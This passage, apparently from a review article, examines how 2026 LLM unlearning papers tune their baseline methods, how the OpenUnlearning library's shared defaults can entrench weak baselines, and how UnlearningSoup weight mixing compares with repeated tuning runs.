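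Publication incentives may add to the imbalance, though this is a conjecture. A paper with a new method has an obvious contribution, while one that finds the old methods roughly equal may look less original. But ICLR published the comparison by Wang, Han and colleagues, and NeurIPS published the one by Dorna and colleagues. The first also introduced a way to equalize retention, and the second introduced a software library. These additions fit the conjecture, but the researchers might have made them anyway because they needed them.

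### How eight recent papers set their baselines

The table covers eight method papers from 2026. They are not a random sample, and they include several unusually careful comparisons, so tuning is probably less common in the field as a whole.

| Paper | How it set the baselines | Baselines include |
|---|---|---|
| Yüce and colleagues (ATWU) | Up to 50 trials each | Gradient difference, DPO, NPO, SimNPO, WGA, SatImp, RMU, JensUn |
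| Shkabrii and colleagues (PINT) | Searched, but on some tests only the learning rate for gradient difference | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL, RMU |
| *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (JensUn++) | Searched learning rate and one loss weight; other settings from OpenUnlearning | Gradient difference, NPO, RMU, PDU, JensUn |
| Tang and Khanna | Searched one setting per method | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO |
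| Yang and colleagues (energy-based method) | Evidently seven runs each for at least five baselines on TOFU | Gradient difference, DPO, NPO, SimNPO, RMU, WGA, SatImp, four guardrails |
| Lu and colleagues | Tuned, with the procedure in an appendix | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, SCRUB, a second-order method, DPO, NPO |
| Ju and colleagues | Recommended or default settings | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU, a method trained on structured refusals |
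| Pan and Wang (ICCU) | No search described | Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, O³, the 2024 guardrail |

Six of the eight papers tuned at least some of their baselines. If the eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such papers that do so would be about 35% to 97%. These papers show that practice varies and that untuned baselines still appeared in 2026, but eight are too few to show how common untuned baselines are.

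"Tuned" also means anything from one setting per method to 50 trials. All eight papers include NPO, so it has become the standard comparison, but most leave out guardrails.

Lu and colleagues ran everything three times, which is unusual. On TOFU with Qwen3-8B, gradient difference had a word overlap of 0.35 ± 0.20 on the retain set, while their own method had 0.72 ± 0.004. Their method clearly did better, but gradient difference varied so much between runs that a single run would not have reliably shown how well it performs.

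### Shared code and shared defaults

OpenUnlearning makes fair comparisons easier. Researchers can add a method by writing one Python class and one settings file, then test it with the library's benchmarks and metrics. Dorna and colleagues have also published more than 450 trained models, so researchers can apply a new metric without training models themselves. However, reusing a model doesn't make up for a poor hyperparameter search when it was trained.

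The settings files also give everyone the same convenient defaults. Dorna and colleagues show how to add a method with an example file that sets the learning rate to $10^{-5}$, the value that TOFU comparisons have copied since 2024. According to the project's leaderboard, the settings supplied for reproducing results are untuned, but Ju and colleagues still used the library's defaults for most of their baselines.

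Shared code can therefore entrench weak baselines. When every team wrote its own version of gradient difference, one team's bad result might conflict with another's and raise questions. If ten teams run the same code, they may all report the same collapsed model, which looks like ten independent confirmations. But shared code also makes disagreements easier to explain, as it did for gradient difference on Llama-3.1-8B.

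A library could reduce the problem by supplying a search range and a search budget for each method instead of a single value. It could also record the model, benchmark and number of trials behind each recommended setting. Researchers who don't have time to tune would then at least know when a setting came from a different model.

### Mixing weights instead of repeating runs

*UnlearningSoup* presents a way to find a good model with less computation. It extends the weight mixing that Wang, Han and colleagues used to equalize retention, and the two studies share several researchers. Yang and colleagues train two models at the unlearning method's recommended settings, with different random seeds. They mix the better one with the original model, using binary search to find the best proportion, then mix the result with the second unlearned model in the same way.

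The search minimizes a distance from the ideal of reciting nothing from the forget set and everything from the retain set:

$$D = 100\sqrt{\text{ES}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1-\text{ES}_{\text{retain}})^2}.$$

A model scores 100 whether it reproduces both sets perfectly or is too damaged to reproduce either. Scoring each mixture takes only seconds, so the two training runs take up nearly all the time.

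Yang and colleagues compared this procedure with the best of seven tuning runs. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B with 20 authors to forget. The combined score covers forgetting and retention, and a language model judges the quality of answers to the forget questions. Higher scores are better throughout. LUNAR redirects the model's activations towards a refusal, and BS-T comes from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*.

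| Method | Combined score, tuned | Combined score, mixed | Answer quality, tuned | Answer quality, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 6.12 | 7.36 | 0.23 | 1.02 |
| NPO | 5.72 | 7.08 | 4.45 | 5.27 |
| SimNPO | 6.89 | 7.10 | 4.98 | 6.13 |
| WGA | 6.75 | 7.49 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| LUNAR | 7.29 | 7.62 | 7.48 | 7.70 |
| BS-T | 7.81 | 8.15 | 7.69 | 7.86 |

For every method, two untuned runs with mixing beat seven tuned runs without it, which suggests that much of the tuning went into finding how far to unlearn. The settings of the two runs also mattered little. On Llama-3.2-3B, varying the learning rate or retain weight between them, instead of the seed, changed the combined score by less than 0.1.

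Mixing also moves gradient difference ahead of SimNPO on this model and shrinks its gap to BS-T from 1.69 to 0.79. That gap shrinks by at least 40% on all six models that Yang and colleagues tested, which supports the claim that better settings narrow the differences between methods. But gradient difference still answers the forget questions very badly, and BS-T stays ahead on both measures.

The combined score is a weak point because it is the root mean square of forgetting and retention, which favours models that do well on one and poorly on the other. The harmonic means that most studies use do not. The original model has forgotten almost nothing, yet it scores 5.22, only half a point less than tuned NPO. The distance $D$, like ES itself, can't detect over-unlearning.

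The reported saving of about 70% comes almost entirely from training two models instead of seven, so it depends on how many runs a team would otherwise have made. The comparison also applies mixing to only one side. For teams that have already made seven runs, Yang and colleagues offer a second procedure that averages the seven tuned models without the original, giving more weight to the better ones and dropping any that make the average worse. Across seven methods and six models, the procedure with two untuned runs scored higher than this one in 26 of 42 cases. Mixing in some of the original model therefore helped about as much as five more tuning runs.

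In comparisons between methods, mixing could replace part of the search if researchers applied it to every method under the same rule. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the result can only be as good as the runs that go into it. Mixing can undo unlearning that went too far, but researchers can't use it to detect that RMU was changing the wrong layer.
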